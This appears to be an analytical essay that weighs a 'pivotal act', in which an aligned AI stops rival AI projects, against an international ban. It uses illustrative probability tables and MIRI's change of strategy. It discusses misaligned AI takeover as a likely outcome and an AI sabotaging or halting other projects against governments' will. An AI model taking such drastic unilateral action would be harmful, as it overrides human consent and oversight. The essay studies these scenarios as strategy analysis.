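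### The case for a trade-off

A comment under Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggests that the two routes lie on a spectrum from technical to political ability. At one extreme, someone who could build an aligned AI the size of a planet in their basement would need no political ability, while at the other, a leader with unlimited political ability, who could take over the whole world, would need no technical ability. The commenter considers both extremes implausible and thinks a realistic strategy needs some of each, and more of one when there is less of the other.

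The trade-off exists because government cooperation reduces what the AI has to do. An AI that must stop every project against the will of every government needs the ability to defeat armies. If most governments help, an AI that searches records for hidden data centres may be enough. The weaker AI is safer to align and test, so the commenter recommends giving an AI no more ability than the job requires, much as a phone app should have as few permissions as possible.

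Better alignment also reduces the need for a ban. In the discussion under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, the commenter who trusted in defence argued that the world would need to enforce a ban after the first AGI almost entirely because alignment might fail.

On a graph with technical ability along the bottom and political ability up the side, a curve can join all the combinations that are just enough to prevent dangerous AI. The curve slopes down because more technical ability means less political ability is needed. Several plans in *AI 2040* help to place points on this curve. The table follows the list of plans in Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* and adds a rough judgement of what each would need.

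| Plan | What happens | Political ability needed | Technical ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | States halt AI indefinitely | Enough for a worldwide ban that lasts | Mostly inspection |
| A | The United States and China slow down together | Enough for a deal between two rivals | Alignment in about a decade |
| B | The United States sabotages China's projects | One determined government | Sabotage, then alignment in the time it gains |
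| C | A leading developer spends some of its lead on safety | Little at first | Alignment within months |
| D | Everyone races at full speed | None | Alignment with no time set aside for it |

Plan S is at the upper left of the graph, since it requires little alignment research and a great deal of diplomacy. Plan A is near the middle. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that under Plan A development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Researchers would have much longer to align each new generation of AI, but two rival governments would have to trust each other's inspections.

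Plan C is at the lower right. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes this plan as one in which a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and will slow down for several months to make its AI safer. The paper calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", so Plan C probably falls short of the curve.

Even if the company succeeded, it would still have to deal with its competitors. It could give them its alignment methods, stay ahead of them, persuade governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Giving away the methods would work only if they were quick and easy enough for a competitor in a hurry to use. Regulation would depend on governments, so a plan that starts with very little political ability may need a lot of it later.

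### Does the curve break at the ends?

Whether one ability can fully replace the other depends on how they combine. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 10. If the scores add up and the world needs a total of 10, a perfect score in one is enough. If they multiply and the world needs a product of 20, someone with a perfect score in one still needs at least 2 in the other.

The technical and political difficulties seem closer to multiplying than adding, because each approach depends on both. Even a brilliant developer needs chips, electricity, employees who keep quiet, and a government that doesn't seize the AI before it is ready. Governments that all agreed on a ban would still need some way to find hidden computers.

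Technical progress could also suddenly raise the political requirement. In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader worried that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted strict limits on sharing research, with Chinese officials always present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm, and each could secretly run superintelligences. A deal would survive only if each government was frightened enough not to do so, even knowing that the other could cheat unnoticed. That takes much more fear than signing a treaty that inspectors can enforce.

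The trade-off therefore holds around the middle of the curve and fails towards the ends. A developer with a little government support can use better technology to make up for much of the support it lacks. A developer that every government is trying to stop probably can't, unless it builds a superintelligence in a basement, which even the commenter thought implausible. For that developer, the need for consent differs in kind from the technical difficulties.

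Critch liked the idea of a trade-off but described it differently. He thinks technical ability mostly helps people act alone for what they believe is the general good, while political ability mostly helps them respect other people's boundaries and consent. If so, two combinations of these abilities could prevent dangerous AI equally well but leave very different people in control of the world.

Political ability can also change suddenly. The commenter who proposed the trade-off thinks that a shock such as COVID-19 may change politicians' priorities, even though it doesn't make them smarter. Someone who already knew everyone at the FDA, and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. MIRI's proposal for an "off switch" is based on similar reasoning: if governments won't halt AI yet, they can at least build the legal and technical means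 to do so in case they change their minds.

### Which route is likelier to work?

If the difficulties differ mostly in degree, the choice depends on how likely each approach is to succeed. The commenter Wentworth thought that acting alone was likelier to succeed by multiple orders of magnitude. A reply defending Critch's essay argued that a company close to AGI might find it only a little harder to get a legitimate authority to shut down the world's AI hardware than to seize that authority for itself. The reply conceded that this would be true in some civilisations and false in others. So the dispute is about how competent our present civilisation is, and no general argument about acting alone can settle that.

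Christiano thinks the chance of successful policy is much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. If the right policy would save the world, anyone who is almost certain that humanity will die must also be almost certain that the policy won't be achieved. Christiano says that this much confidence might suit someone who knew a lot more about the details of government than he does, but that Yudkowsky doesn't appear to know that much.

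Each route works only if several things all go right, so its chance of success is a product:

- P(act works) = P(a willing developer leads) × P(it aligns its AI in time) × P(the AI stops everyone else) × P(they stay stopped)
- P(ban works) = P(the main powers agree in time) × P(they bring in or stop everyone else) × P(the ban holds long enough) × P(somebody finds a safe way to end it)

Each probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps. The table gives two sets of invented numbers, which differ only in the chances of alignment and of agreement.

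| Step | Pessimistic about governments | Pessimistic about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A willing developer leads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It aligns its AI in time | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| The AI stops everyone else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| They stay stopped | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the act works | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| The main powers agree in time | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| They bring in or stop everyone else | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The ban holds long enough | 0.6 | 0.6 |
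| Somebody finds a safe way to end it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the ban works | 1.5% | 5.9% |

In the first column, the act is about four times as likely to work as the ban, while in the second, the ban is more than five times as likely to work as the act. Neither set of numbers is absurd, so people can reasonably disagree about the ranking. Wentworth's claim requires more extreme numbers. For the act to be even 100 times as likely to work as the ban, with everything else in the first column unchanged, the chance of the main powers agreeing would have to be only about 0.2%.

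The AI Futures Project is much more hopeful about an agreement than that. According to Timewell, it gives its recommended deal a 3% to 15% chance of happening and considers a full-speed race most likely, at 25% to 50%. These figures may be out of date, because its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already changed his estimate for the deal by the time he spoke to Lawfare. If 3% and 15% replace the chances of agreement in the table, the ban has a 0.9% to 4.4% chance of working, which overlaps with the range for the act.

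Long products like these can mislead in both directions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions, all of which must hold. If each had an independent 90% chance, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. But a step can also succeed in more than one way. If governments have a 5% chance of agreeing now and, failing that, a 20% chance after an accident that people survive, their overall chance is 24%.

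People could also try both routes, but the attempts might interfere with each other. If they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 6.9% with the second column's numbers. But if news of the planned act made governments a quarter less likely to agree, the ban's chance would fall to 4.4% and the combined chance to 5.4%, which is less than the 5.9% from trying the ban alone. With the first column's numbers, adding the act would be worthwhile even if it ruined the ban completely. So Critch's warning about the effects of planning an act could be entirely correct and still not settle the question for someone with Wentworth's estimates.

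### What is a delay worth?

A temporary ban would give researchers more time to solve alignment, so political success makes technical success more likely. Suppose researchers solve alignment at an average rate of *s* a year, and the ban collapses at an average rate of *c* a year. If the ban is meant to last *T* years, the chance that they solve alignment before it collapses or expires is *s*/(*s* + *c*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*s* + *c*)*T*)).

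The table uses *s* = 5% a year. Seven months, the average lead American models have had over Chinese ones, represents the time available without an agreement.

| Time available | No risk of collapse | 3% risk a year | 10% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 years | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| 30 years | 78% | 57% | 33% |

Ten years are worth a lot even if the agreement is fragile. Another 20 years add 23 points if the risk of collapse is 3% a year, but only seven if it is 10%. Supporters of Plan A and Plan S disagree partly about this risk. Supporters of Plan A have run war games in which such agreements often broke down, so they want to use the time to have stronger AIs do safety research. People who want a longer halt tend to think that alignment is much harder, and that any AI that could do the hardest parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust.

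The assumption of a steady 5% is questionable because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to be fairly easy (*s* = 20%) or nearly impossible (*s* = 1%). With no risk of collapse, ten years would give a 48% chance of solving it, and the next 20 years would add only 15 percentage points. Most of the benefit would come early because people would probably solve alignment quickly if it were easy, and would be unlikely to solve it even in 30 years if it were nearly impossible.

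Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. He argues that progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complicated for humans to understand. According to a summary of the interview, he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. If he is right on both points, a delay matters more than who uses the AI afterwards.

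A delay would also help anyone who still wanted a pivotal act. If ten extra years raised the chance of alignment in the table's second column from 5% to 34%, the act's chance of working would rise from about 1% to 7%, so even a supporter of the act would have good reason to campaign for a temporary ban first.

### Why did MIRI change its strategy?

MIRI, the institute most closely associated with pivotal acts, now campaigns for a ban. In 2017 it hoped that somebody would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to end the period in which AI could cause extinction. It began a new research programme that year. In December 2020, Soares reported that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it began to focus on an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

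MIRI once put much more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because the difficulties of a worldwide agreement seemed so obvious. It gives two reasons for changing its mind. First, it lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Second, its efforts to communicate the danger went better than expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for action against AI was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to doomsday.

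MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats both reasons and describes policy work as hopeful only relative to other plans. In its strategy update, MIRI had written that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

This ranks two small probabilities, and the ranking can reverse while both stay small. Suppose MIRI had once given the act a 2% chance of success and a ban 0.5%, and later changed these to 0.3% and 1%. It would have switched to a plan that it still expected to fail 99 times out of 100. MIRI published no such figures, but its statements fit this pattern better than they fit confidence in governments. Events since then give its political hopes only modest support. Politicians discuss extinction far more than they did in 2022, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on what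 it may build.

MIRI was also deciding how to use its own staff, which is a narrower question than what the world should do. A small organisation whose research had failed might sensibly turn to campaigning even if alignment research had better prospects elsewhere. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work to support safety standards would do more good than public campaigning. A reader of the announcement expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to discourage people from technical research.

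MIRI's change of strategy is better evidence about whether the difficulties differ in kind or degree than about either route's chance of success. If MIRI had considered an international ban impossible in principle, a popular article and a friendly Senate hearing would not have changed its plans. It considered both routes unlikely to succeed, then became less hopeful about the technical one and more hopeful about a ban, and switched when a ban seemed more likely to work.
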